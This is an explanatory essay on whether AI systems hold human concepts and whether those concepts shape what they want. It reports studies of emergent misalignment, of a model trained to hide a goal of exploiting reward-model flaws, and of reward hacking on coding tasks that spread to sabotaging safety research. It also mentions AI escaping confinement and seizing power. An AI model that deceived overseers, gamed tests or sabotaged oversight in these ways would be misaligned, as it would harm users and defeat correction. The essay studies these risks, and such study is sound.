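Yudkowsky gives "easy to understand" as an example of a reflective concept. Ease depends on who is doing the task, though people tend to treat it as a property of the task itself. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers, for example, is hard for a person but trivial for a calculator. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with nothing like human effort might lack the concept. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or only by whether it can predict them. He added that ease of understanding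 may be general enough that such an AI would have a counterpart anyway.

Other people in the discussion suggested further examples of reflective concepts. Much of what people want for its own sake is to feel certain ways or to have some control over their own futures, and both refer back to the person who wants them. Marriage is also partly reflective. After an annulment, a Catholic priest may say that a couple were never married while a neighbour says they were, because the priest and the neighbour weigh religion and law differently. But the neighbour can easily learn how the priest uses the word, so a reflective concept need not be mysterious.

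The main reply to Yudkowsky was that people are part of the environment, so a system that has to predict them needs a model of what they want, because treating them as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The commenter who made this argument thought, less confidently, that it also covers the values people would hold after more reflection. Someone watching a young cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will come to care about. A teacher can better predict students' mistakes in a maths test by knowing the right answers. Similarly, a system could better predict people's muddled attempts to explain their values if it knew what they were trying to say.

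Another participant imagined meeting an intelligent alien species. A person could in principle learn what the aliens value, and what they find easy to understand, by studying them from outside.

These replies show that "easy" in the example could mean easy for the system or easy for people. What is easy for a system depends on its own makeup, so a system unlike us will find different things easy. But it can still learn what is easy for people, just as it learns facts about birds. Yudkowsky gave a good reason to expect differences in what is easy for the system itself, but developers mostly need it to know what is easy for people. A system without this knowledge would also be less dangerous in one respect. The participant who imagined the aliens pointed out that it might be bad at talking its way out of confinement, because its arguments would be too complicated for anyone to follow.

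The argument from prediction is weaker for situations that nobody has faced. A system learns to predict people from what they say and do, and they haven't yet said or done anything in those situations. One sceptic in the discussion doubted that such cases even have a right answer. What people pursue often differs from what they claim to value, and the sceptic thought that neither forms a framework that would work far from ordinary life. If so, a system could have an excellent model of human values that still doesn't determine whether an unprecedented option is good.

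### Values that refer to things people can't see

Wentworth had described a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about how the world is, not just how it looks to them. But they can describe what they care about only in terms of their own model of the world. Their values are a function of that model's latent variables, the things in it that explain what they observe. For example, a person can want a stranger on another continent to be happy. If nothing the person does will ever affect the stranger, no record of the person's behaviour could reveal that wish.

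Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking which world they prefer. In two of the worlds, a genocide is taking place. Newspapers report it in one, and the killers hide it in the other. Suppose that 10 per cent of pictures from the first world show some sign of the genocide, but only 0.1 per cent of pictures from the second do. A person who sees 20 pictures from each world has an 88 per cent chance of noticing the reported genocide and a 2 per cent chance of noticing the hidden one, so they will usually rank the world with the reported genocide lower. The AI may conclude that people dislike news about mass graves and would prefer genocides to be hidden.

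Having people rank the AI's actions instead of pictures may not be better, because they can't foresee all the consequences of an action. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

Some latent variables don't correspond to anything real. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for them. If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it will inherit the person's mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. Wentworth thought the problem was solvable for at least some concepts, such as trees. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien would notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem about natural latents makes this idea precise, but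 it assumes that both minds make the same predictions. A person who believes in ghosts and an AI that doesn't may make different ones.

### Moral concepts inside language models

Researchers have begun to look directly for moral concepts in language models. Most use moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later.

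*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the first five in 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the others were versions of them trained further to follow instructions. The team assembled about 200 short scenarios for each concern and found its direction by subtracting mean activations. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by concern.

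Every direction separated the relevant posts from the baseline in every base model, so these concepts formed before any training in how to behave, as Carlsmith's argument about motivation requires. But the separation was modest. Given one relevant post and one baseline post chosen at random, guessing would identify the relevant one half the time. The weakest directions identified it a little over 55 per cent of the time. The strongest, for sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, would identify it about 69 per cent of the time if the scores followed a bell curve. Even these figures come from the layer that worked best for each direction.

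Later training changed the directions but did not create them. It made care stand out more in one Llama model, but made all five concerns harder to tell apart in Qwen2.5-7B. So the training that developers use to make a model behave well can also make a concept less distinct.

Yu and colleagues also steered the models while the models answered a standard questionnaire about morality. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. So the directions can affect a model's answers about morality, and don't merely reflect the topic of the text.

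*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how the six moral concerns relate to one another. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three open base models to tell moral sentences from neutral ones of similar length and topic. The average cosine similarity between the six probe directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For a matched set of non-moral concepts it was 0.013, or almost exactly perpendicular. Identical directions would have suggested that the models only detect that a text involves morality, and perpendicular ones would have suggested six unrelated concepts, so the models seem to treat the moral concerns as different but related.

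The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind communities, will form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. But the test could not have settled the question, because six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten.

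Reblitz-Richardson trained further probes on dilemmas that set one concern against another. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. These probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences 94 per cent of the time. The directions for the two concerns accounted for some of each dilemma's direction, but less than half, so the models seem to represent something about the conflict itself. But another language model, Claude, wrote most of the sentences, so the probes may have learned something about how Claude writes when the subject is moral.

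Both studies measure whether a model can tell what a text is about. A sermon praising loyalty and an account of a betrayal both concern loyalty, so a loyalty detector should respond to both. The studies don't measure whether the model can judge what loyalty requires in a hard case, which is the ability that matters if loyalty is a goal. The method also can find only distinctions that people already draw, as is true of any concept direction.

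### Emotions, learned from outside

Emotions are a better test of Yudkowsky's claim because concepts such as joy and dread depend heavily on what it is like to be human. Psychologists often describe emotions on two scales, from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and from calm to excited (arousal). Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found that emotion directions in three open models form a circle in a plane with the same two axes. The positions of 44,728 words along these axes correlated with people's ratings of the words. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports the same two scales in emotion features from sparse autoencoders, in two languages and different model families.

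The argument from prediction would lead us to expect this. Whether or not the models feel anything, they have picked up how human feelings relate to one another by learning to predict what people write. But this is only a rough outline, since two numbers aren't enough to distinguish grief from disappointment very well, let alone to determine when grief is worth having.

Sun and colleagues also changed how often the models refused requests, and how much they flattered users, by steering along the two axes. Their explanation is that words typical of refusals have different emotional associations from words typical of compliance, so pushing the model towards one mood makes one set of words more likely. If they are right, steering changed the behaviour without changing any judgement about whether to help. Some of the shifts in the morality questionnaire could have the same cause, since agreeing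 strongly with a statement about cruelty may also depend partly on word choice.

### Do human-like representations make values easier to learn?

A system without a ready-made concept of fairness could still learn one quickly if it saw the same similarities between actions as people do. Suppose a learner knows that people give stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper a moral score of 10 out of 100, and paying for a coffee a score of 80. It could guess the score for refusing to pay a taxi driver by averaging the known scores, weighted by similarity. If it gives stealing a weight of 0.8 and paying for the coffee 0.2, it guesses 24. If it relies more on the word "pay" and reverses the weights, it guesses 66.

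Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea with 50 actions, including those three. They asked 200 people how similar the actions were, and asked another 200 to rate them on one of ten qualities, such as morality, honesty, fairness or difficulty. They also obtained a table of similarities from each of 20 language models.

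A simple learning program then used one of these tables to learn one set of ratings. It spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the actions and finding out roughly how people had rated its choice. Afterwards it chose among the other 25 without feedback.

The learner generally did better on the new actions when its table was more like the human one. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. When Wynn and colleagues gave it the human table, it chose immoral actions about 18 times in 1,000 rounds, compared with 438 times when the table was based on the length of each description.

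Difficulty was the exception, with a correlation of −0.24 that was not statistically significant. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on each person's abilities. The result seems to support Yudkowsky, since difficulty is the quality on their list closest to his "easy to understand". But when the learner used the human table, the new actions it chose had an average difficulty rating of 66, compared with 43 when it used the table based on length. People's similarity judgements therefore contain useful information about difficulty. The language models' tables, none of which correlated with the human one above 0.40, may not have captured that information.

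The study gives some reason to think that shared concepts make it easier to attach a goal to the right concept, as well as making it more likely that the system has that concept. But the conditions were favorable. The learner always received an accurate, if slightly noisy, account of what people thought, and it never chose from more than 25 actions, whereas a capable system might consider millions.

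### Why a close match might not be enough

An approximate concept can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Carlsmith compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. A system can recognise cats well even if its concept differs from ours in a few odd cases. But if it searches for the image that best fits its concept, it may choose one of those cases.

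Suppose a system's concept of a good outcome matches ours except for one option in a million, which it rates far too highly. If it considers n options, the chance that it comes across at least one of these errors is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ:

| Options considered | Chance of meeting an overrated one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 1 million | 63 per cent |
| 10 million | 99.995 per cent |

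A system that almost always judges single options correctly will still almost always choose one it has misjudged when it looks for the best of ten million, because the misjudged options have the highest scores. The altered photographs that fool image classifiers come from a search of this kind.

This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone tries hard to maximise it. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's post, treats the law as the reason the pointers problem is hard, since an approximate account of human values is almost never good enough to optimise. Asking people to approve each option wouldn't solve this, because a search for options that people will approve finds ones that look good but aren't.

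Yudkowsky had long made a related argument, that human value is fragile. As Carlsmith recounts in the earlier essay *An even deeper atheism*, Yudkowsky held that the future could lose nearly all its worth if a powerful system's values left out just one part of ours. For example, a system with no concept of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. One that didn't care about contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a pleasant life.

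Carlsmith does not find this conclusive. The examples involve rather specific omissions, and the general argument needs a further step. It has to show that, among the options a slightly wrong set of values rates highest, the ratings have so little to do with the right values that the top option is no better than a random arrangement of matter. Nobody has worked out rigorously when this happens, but it depends on the errors. In the example of the ten million options, the result would be much less alarming if the concept overrated the odd option only slightly.

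The argument also seems to prove too much, because people's values differ from one another. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Carlsmith also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that run together through San Francisco and then split towards different destinations. Under most moral theories, stealing from the poor is wrong, but the theories differ greatly on how to remake the universe. If small differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, then most people would be a danger to one another if they had that much power. A plausible response is that AI systems may differ from people far more than people differ from each other. But the argument then depends on how large the differences are, which researchers can try to measure.

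Yudkowsky no longer puts much weight on near misses. In a more recent comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that current methods are too crude to produce an AI that cares about love and happiness but has forgotten about music. He expects an AI to get parts of our values roughly right in training and then to favour something very different when it has more options.

### Rejecting bad actions instead of seeking the best world

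In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that a system with slightly wrong values would create a worthless world if it optimised them without limit, but he denies that developers need to build a system that optimises this way. Yudkowsky uses "sovereign" for an AI that people could safely leave to run the future without any further say, and the values of such an AI would have to be almost exactly right. Carlsmith's aim is an AI that follows instructions safely, and he thinks its values can be much less exact.

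This is because safety would rest mainly on how the AI judges its own actions. An honest person rejects lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, without trying to minimise the number of lies in the world or find the most honest thing anyone could say. Carlsmith hopes that an AI could rule out resisting shutdown or seizing power in the same way.

A slightly wrong concept might do this job well enough. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. People's own concepts of honesty also differ slightly. If Bob and Sally agree about all everyday cases, and you trust Sally to be honest in some strange new situation, you needn't assume that Bob will lie in it. If an AI looked for the most schmonest action available, the result might be odd, but there is no particular reason to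 expect it to involve taking over the world.

Carlsmith compares an AI that picks out the actions its instructions allow to a classifier that picks out photographs of cats. The classifier is alien in some respects, as the altered photographs show, but it usually works well on photographs unlike those it trained on. Similarly, the AI has to be right, or at least not catastrophically wrong, about the dangerous actions it actually encounters, but it doesn't have to agree with people about every conceivable action. Carlsmith adds that the AI would have to be far more reliable than an image classifier, and that an alien concept makes it harder to predict which cases the AI will get wrong.

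The analogy leaves out search. A classifier labels the photographs it is given, whereas an AI with a difficult task generates plans and looks for the one that works best. If the task is to make as much money as possible, dishonest plans will often work better than honest ones, so the search will favour any dishonest plan that the AI's concept of honesty fails to exclude. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. When a questioner raised this point in December 2025, Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how a system will generalise. In the essay he already treats this problem as perhaps the main obstacle to building a corrigible AI that pursues long-term results.

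Ruling out actions still has an advantage over maximising a concept. A system that maximises a flawed concept is drawn to every option the concept overrates. If it uses the concept only to exclude actions, failing to exclude a bad one does harm only if that action would also help with the task. Suppose again that the AI considers ten million plans, and that it wrongly accepts one bad plan for every million it considers, or about ten in total. If the task is to summarise a report, perhaps one bad plan in 10,000 would do the job better than the best acceptable plan, so the expected number of wrongly accepted plans that would do so is 0.001. If the task is to make money and half of the bad plans would earn more, the expected number is five. How exact the match must be therefore depends on how widely the system searches and on how often the actions people want to exclude would help with its task.

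Developers have some control over both, since they can give an AI narrower tasks and fewer opportunities to do damage. Carlsmith relies on measures like these for systems of intermediate ability, and he hopes those systems will help make later ones safe. He is much less comfortable about superintelligent systems. He thinks that if their motives were alien, relying on them to reject every chance to seize power might work but would be extremely dangerous.

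Carlsmith points out that people have at least sketched arguments that value is fragile, but nobody has offered a comparable argument that corrigibility is. Such an argument would have to show that a slight change in how an AI judges its actions usually leads it to seek power catastrophically, even when the change doesn't affect its behavior in training. Researchers could gather some evidence without waiting for a theory by having a model choose from ever larger sets of plans in a safe test environment and recording how often it picks a plan that it considers permissible but people do not.

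## Does having human concepts show what a system wants?

A system whose concept of honesty matched ours in every case, even unusual ones, could still lie. A con artist needs to know what a victim trusts, hopes for and fears, and uses that knowledge to take the victim's money. Representing something means carrying information about it, while wanting something means choosing options because they will bring it about. Sceptics argue that nearly all the evidence of shared concepts concerns what systems represent rather than what they want.

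### Perfect similarity, opposite choices

As a point of logic, the sceptics are right. Two systems, A and B, could assign the same vector h(x) to every option x. The vector's two numbers measure how well informed the option leaves the user and how much effort it takes. Both compute the score w·h(x) with weights w = (2, −1), but A picks the option with the highest score and B picks the one with the lowest.

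| Option | h(x) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Say nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Lie | (−3, 1) | −7 |

A tells the truth and B lies, but their representations are identical, so their neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1, and a probe trained on one works equally well on the other. Comparing their scores doesn't distinguish them either. We could rebuild B to compute −w·h(x) and pick the highest, and it would behave exactly as before. The CKA between its scores and A's would still be 1, because CKA depends on products of pairs of scores, and (−u)(−v) = uv.

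A high similarity score can also hide a missing concept. Suppose a person's representation has 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance. A system shares 99 of them but lacks the one that records whether people have consented. Over many inputs, each feature contributes equally to the sums in the formula for linear CKA, so:

CKA = 99 / √(100 × 99) = √0.99 ≈ 0.995

The score would be the same if the missing feature were wallpaper colour instead of consent. If consent had only a tenth of the variance of each other feature, omitting it would give a score of 0.99995. But the system would still have no representation of consent for a goal to depend on.

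These examples show what is possible, but not what training tends to produce. One trained network partly resembles them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network trained by reinforcement learning to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. They found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the cheese's position. The network therefore represented where the cheese was, but this information only partly determined where the mouse went.

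### The argument over GPT-4

Researchers argued over this distinction in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Yudkowsky's much older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines someone wishing their mother were far from the centre of a burning building. A device that granted the wish literally could throw her out of a window, because the wish leaves out almost everything else the person wants, such as her being alive and unhurt.

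In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett took such stories as warnings about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of specifying a function that a machine could use to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. He argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look much easier, because its judgements of outcomes were nearly as good as an average person's and anyone could get them by asking. He thought developers might soon be able to use a model's answers as an adequate human value function.

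Barnett argued that MIRI had once expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI pursue them, and that specifying them had turned out to be easier than expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people, or that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to find people hard to predict. He had stressed the complexity of wishes because it complicates what developers must put into an AI's preferences, and he saw putting anything there reliably as the hard part. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help if the machine could work but are no reason to think it can.

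Both sides could cite Soares's earlier paper, *The Value Learning Problem*. It described safely extracting preferences from a model of a person as a hard task, which supports Barnett's reading. But Soares pointed out that the abstract also warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and not act on them.

The more useful part of the dispute concerned how much an available value function helps. One participant suggested that it makes the target much simpler to describe, because a developer could write "call GPT and ask it what's good" instead of spelling out human values. Barnett agreed that this was a reasonable summary. Another participant objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves part of the alignment problem. The comparison is a little unfair, since a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a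 language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. But the developer would still have to get the short instruction into whatever controls the system's choices.

Even then, good concepts might not improve the odds. As another participant in the discussion explained, a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, so only the difference between goals matters. Suppose that training favours goals that are simple to specify, and that each extra bit makes a goal half as likely. With a poor model of the world, the intended goal might take 1,000 bits to specify and a harmful rival 990. With a good model, they might take 20 and 10, but the rival would still be 1,024 times as likely as the intended goal.

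Training on human language might change how many bits a model needs to represent the intended goal compared with its rivals. People often write about honesty, so a model that learns from their writing may represent it compactly, while many strange alternatives have no ready-made representation. If each extra bit halves a goal's probability, an intended goal that took 12 bits would be four times as likely as a rival that took 14. But the rivals include familiar concepts too, such as pleasing the person who gives the rating. Learning from human text therefore probably reduces the chance of a bizarre goal more than the chance of an ordinary bad one.

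A critic also questioned Yudkowsky's point that training corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals, arguing that trainers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise bad predictions. But a system that wants to be honest and one that merely expects to gain from appearing honest will receive the same penalties unless training includes cases where their motives lead to different choices. Developers can add such cases only if they can think of them and judge the answers.

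In a later comment on the essay, Barnett put more weight on what language models do. They usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, instead of following the words to a disastrous extreme. This is better evidence about motivation than their answers to moral questions, and it counts against the old picture of a machine that follows a badly worded goal to the letter. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with far more power or in untested situations.

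### Why a concept might help a goal to form

A system that has a human concept may also be more likely to form goals about it. Quintin Pope argued in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), much as Carlsmith did, that evolution couldn't reward our ancestors for pursuing a concept they didn't have.

*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches Could be Used*, an essay on aligning AI with current training methods, compares a concept to a knob that training can turn up. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.) The human genome had no such knob for valuing genetic fitness, but a language model has some understanding of kindness, which training could in principle find and strengthen.

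A reader objected that our ancestors understood what grandchildren were. A strong desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have increased their reproductive fitness far more than our jumble of desires for comfort, status and sex. But the reader liked the thought of a couple of grandchildren and disliked the thought of 100. So although people had this useful concept, evolution mostly did not shape their desires around it.

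The essay's author answered that having the concept is only one condition. People would also have to use it in their plans, those plans would have to work, and some genetic changes would have to make people more likely to plan this way. This makes the argument more plausible but weaker, because the concept is now only one of several necessary conditions, and the others might be missing.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that natural selection changes only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights that determine a network's behaviour. They think training is more like a child's upbringing than like evolution. A child who grows up where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest will very likely come to agree.

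Direct access to the weights makes it easier for training to strengthen a concept, but it doesn't determine which one. By the time developers train a model to be honest, it has concepts of honesty, of sounding honest and of what raters approve of. If all three lead to the same answers during training, any of them can be strengthened. A child's upbringing also builds on an inherited readiness to copy other people and care what they think, and it isn't clear that a network has anything equivalent.

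### Choosing the goal directly

Wentworth proposed a way to avoid relying on what training selects. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he suggested that developers with very good interpretability tools could "just retarget the search", in three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept of the thing they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve a goal.
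3. Rewire that process so that its goal is the concept they found.

This would be easy in the example of systems A and B, because the representation, the weights and the rule for choosing are separate. Anyone who knew where they were could make B choose as A does. In a trained network, the proposal depends on the concept existing in a usable form, which is the natural abstraction hypothesis again, and on the network having a general search process whose goal can be changed.

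The maze network gives some support to the second assumption. Mini and colleagues could partly control where the mouse went by editing the channels that tracked the cheese. But the network had learned only to find its way through mazes.

A commenter on Wentworth's proposal doubted that capable systems would have a separate, general search. Such systems can't consider every plan, so most of the work of searching is choosing which ones to consider, and training may tune that step to one goal. For example, another commenter noted that the chess engine Stockfish uses rules specialised for winning and tables of solved endgames. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, the rules would favour the wrong moves and the tables would be useless.

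Wentworth answered that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between two points, ignoring walls, is a rough guide to how far apart they are, whatever the destination. People also take on new goals all the time. Wentworth described a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settling neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad before Christmas, all without separate training for each task.

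This shows that a mind can search flexibly, but not that someone could pick out the goal and replace it. A person who agrees to find housing still has other reasons for doing the job well, such as loyalty or the need for a salary. Changing the task wouldn't change those reasons. Wentworth specified that developers should change only the outermost goal and leave the system free to set its own subgoals. Developers would therefore have to tell the outermost goal apart from all the others.

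Locating the concept is also difficult. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that a network may have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but very fuzzy ones. Retargeting would then make the system search for whatever best fits a fuzzy concept, and this use requires the closest match between the system's concept and the human one. Wentworth acknowledged that the method wasn't robust enough for a superintelligence, since aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a system's own terms than "human values".

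Still, the proposal shows how shared concepts could be valuable even if a system's goals don't tend to form around them. If the tools worked, developers would no longer have to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They would still have to choose the right goal and check that no other process was influencing the system's actions.

### When bad code makes a bad character

Until developers can set goals directly, they depend on what training selects. In 2025, researchers found a case in which training seemed to select a human concept that nobody wanted.

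In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The data contained nothing about politics, ethics or the future of AI. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time. For instance, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

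The controls are more informative than the main result. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did a model trained on the same insecure code after the requests were changed so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. Writing insecure code no longer suggested ill will in that context. What the model learned therefore depended on what the behaviour would mean if a person did it.

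In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) made an open Qwen model with 14 billion weights misaligned by training it on bad medical advice. To find what had changed inside it, they subtracted its mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction also reduced misalignment in models trained on other kinds of harmful advice, so separate training runs on different subjects had come to depend on much the same direction.

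The same group then asked why the models didn't just learn to give bad medical advice. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) reports that they could produce this narrow behaviour, but only by penalising the model for changing its answers on other subjects. General misalignment fitted the training data more efficiently and was more stable when they added noise. A broad disposition to do harm was apparently easier for the network to adopt than a rule about medicine. Carlsmith would expect an existing concept to affect the result of training in this way, though here the concept was a bad one.

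In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI identified features that seem to control the effect. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad answers, and found that a feature they called the toxic persona had become more active. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the retrained model suppressed them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

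These studies show more than steering experiments do, because ordinary training changed how the model used the concept, and the model then behaved differently on subjects the training didn't cover. They are much better evidence about how dispositions form than any similarity score.

These results don't show that the models had acquired stable goals. GPT-4o still answered most of the questions acceptably, and its bad answers didn't form a consistent plan. Many of the tests also involved only writing text. A model that writes about enslaving people may be continuing in a villain's voice without choosing actions that would bring it about. This difference matters less once a model can send email and run programs, because what it writes in that voice may include commands that the computer carries out.

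### Are models choosing a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general explanation of such results. Language models learn from human text to simulate many kinds of character, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then partly evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

Some made-up numbers show how this could explain the control with the computer security class. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious character would write insecure code unasked 50 per cent of the time, and a decent one would do so 5 per cent of the time, through carelessness. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by ten, so three of them bring the odds to about even. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would write it equally often, so the odds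 wouldn't change.

This account explains the direction of the change better than its size. Taken literally, the calculation implies that after 6,000 examples the model should be practically certain that the Assistant is malicious, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about a fifth of the test questions. It may have learned something narrower, such as malice in settings that resemble coding, or a mixture of characters.

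It is also hard to refute, because human writing includes saints, murderers, bureaucrats and deranged computers, so almost any behaviour will fit some character. Barnett and colleagues face a similar problem. They argue that the bad behaviour Yudkowsky and Soares present as evidence of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, is all distinctly human. They are right that these cases don't support alien drives in particular, but people have done most things that a chatbot could do, so "human drives" would explain nearly any list of bad behaviour. The useful tests are those where an explanation has to predict which change to the training will matter, as with the changed request for insecure code.

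Another criticism is that the character a model plays may not be the whole system. Marks and colleagues themselves discuss whether the network might have aims of its own and use the Assistant only as a mask. In an online debate about how human language models are, one sceptic pointed to traits that no character explains. A model can write a whole file of code in one pass without tiring, and may begin each session with no memory of the last. A model trained on alien writing would presumably have the same traits.

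The other side in that debate replied that the alien model couldn't predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma. If a model trained on human text can, and its prediction determines which command a computer runs, then a human concept is guiding what the computer does. That much is right, and it doesn't require the network to want anything in the way a person does. But the reply assumes that the network will keep acting on its prediction of a decent person's response. The same network can also predict a fraudster's response, and something has to determine which prediction it acts on.

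Barnett and colleagues think it is implausible that hidden motives lie behind the friendly behaviour of today's models. They compare the suspicion to fearing that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison supports asking for specific evidence, but we trust colleagues partly because we know a lot about what people are like, and we lack that background knowledge about networks.

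Human motives would not necessarily be safe either. A commenter on the same essay pointed out that a selfish person who became superintelligent could also be a disaster. Researchers would have no trouble understanding a human concept of revenge or domination in an AI system, but the system could still be dangerous.

### A hidden goal that people could find

Human concepts can also help people discover a bad goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have one. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of a person. The team wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in such reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents, then trained it to exploit some of the flaws.

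The model went on to exploit flaws it had read about but never practised exploiting. It seems to have learned something like "do whatever reward models score highly" rather than a list of separate habits. Carlsmith's argument predicts this pattern, because the model had the concept before the team trained the matching behaviour. A stricter test would compare the model with a copy given the same behavioural training that never read the documents.

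Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that could examine its weights and training data worked out the goal, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model, which had learned to conceal its goal when asked.

This is encouraging, but the designers had chosen a goal that people could describe and had taught it through documents in plain English. The successful teams could search the training data for those documents. If a goal arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find. The experiment shows that investigators can find a hidden goal built from human concepts, but it doesn't show that hidden goals will generally be built from them.

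### Training on long tasks

Most of these experiments made modest changes to a model that had already learned from vast amounts of human text. Short training can easily fit the new examples by strengthening a disposition the network already has. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, such as building a working program, and there are reasons to doubt that human concepts will shape what a model wants as strongly under that kind of training.

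A reward can give a model very little information about how to act. An example of a good answer shows the model every word it should produce, but a long task might involve 1,000 actions and end in a pass or a fail, which carries at most one bit of information about all of them. Many combinations of motive and method can earn the same reward, including some that no character in human writing has.

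Longer training can also overcome any advantage that a character gets from being familiar from human text, if another way of working earns more reward. Suppose an honest approach passes a coding task 60 per cent of the time, while one that cheats when stuck passes 70 per cent. In a simple model of reinforcement, each round multiplies each approach's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If cheating starts at 1 per cent, it reaches half after about 30 rounds and 99 per cent after about 60.

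So far, the human meaning of behaviour has still mattered under reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model for giving wrong answers to narrow sets of questions, and it too became misaligned more broadly. Its written reasoning sometimes described it as playing a "bad boy" persona. However, these tasks were short, and the researchers directly rewarded bad answers.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used a setup closer to ordinary training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage AI safety research, although the training never rewarded either.

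The team then changed one line of the instructions the model received during training, to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The tasks and rewards were the same, so the difference came from what cheating meant. Breaking a rule is different from having permission to ignore it, and the network generalised as if it drew that distinction. This is the best evidence that human concepts can shape motivation even under reinforcement learning.

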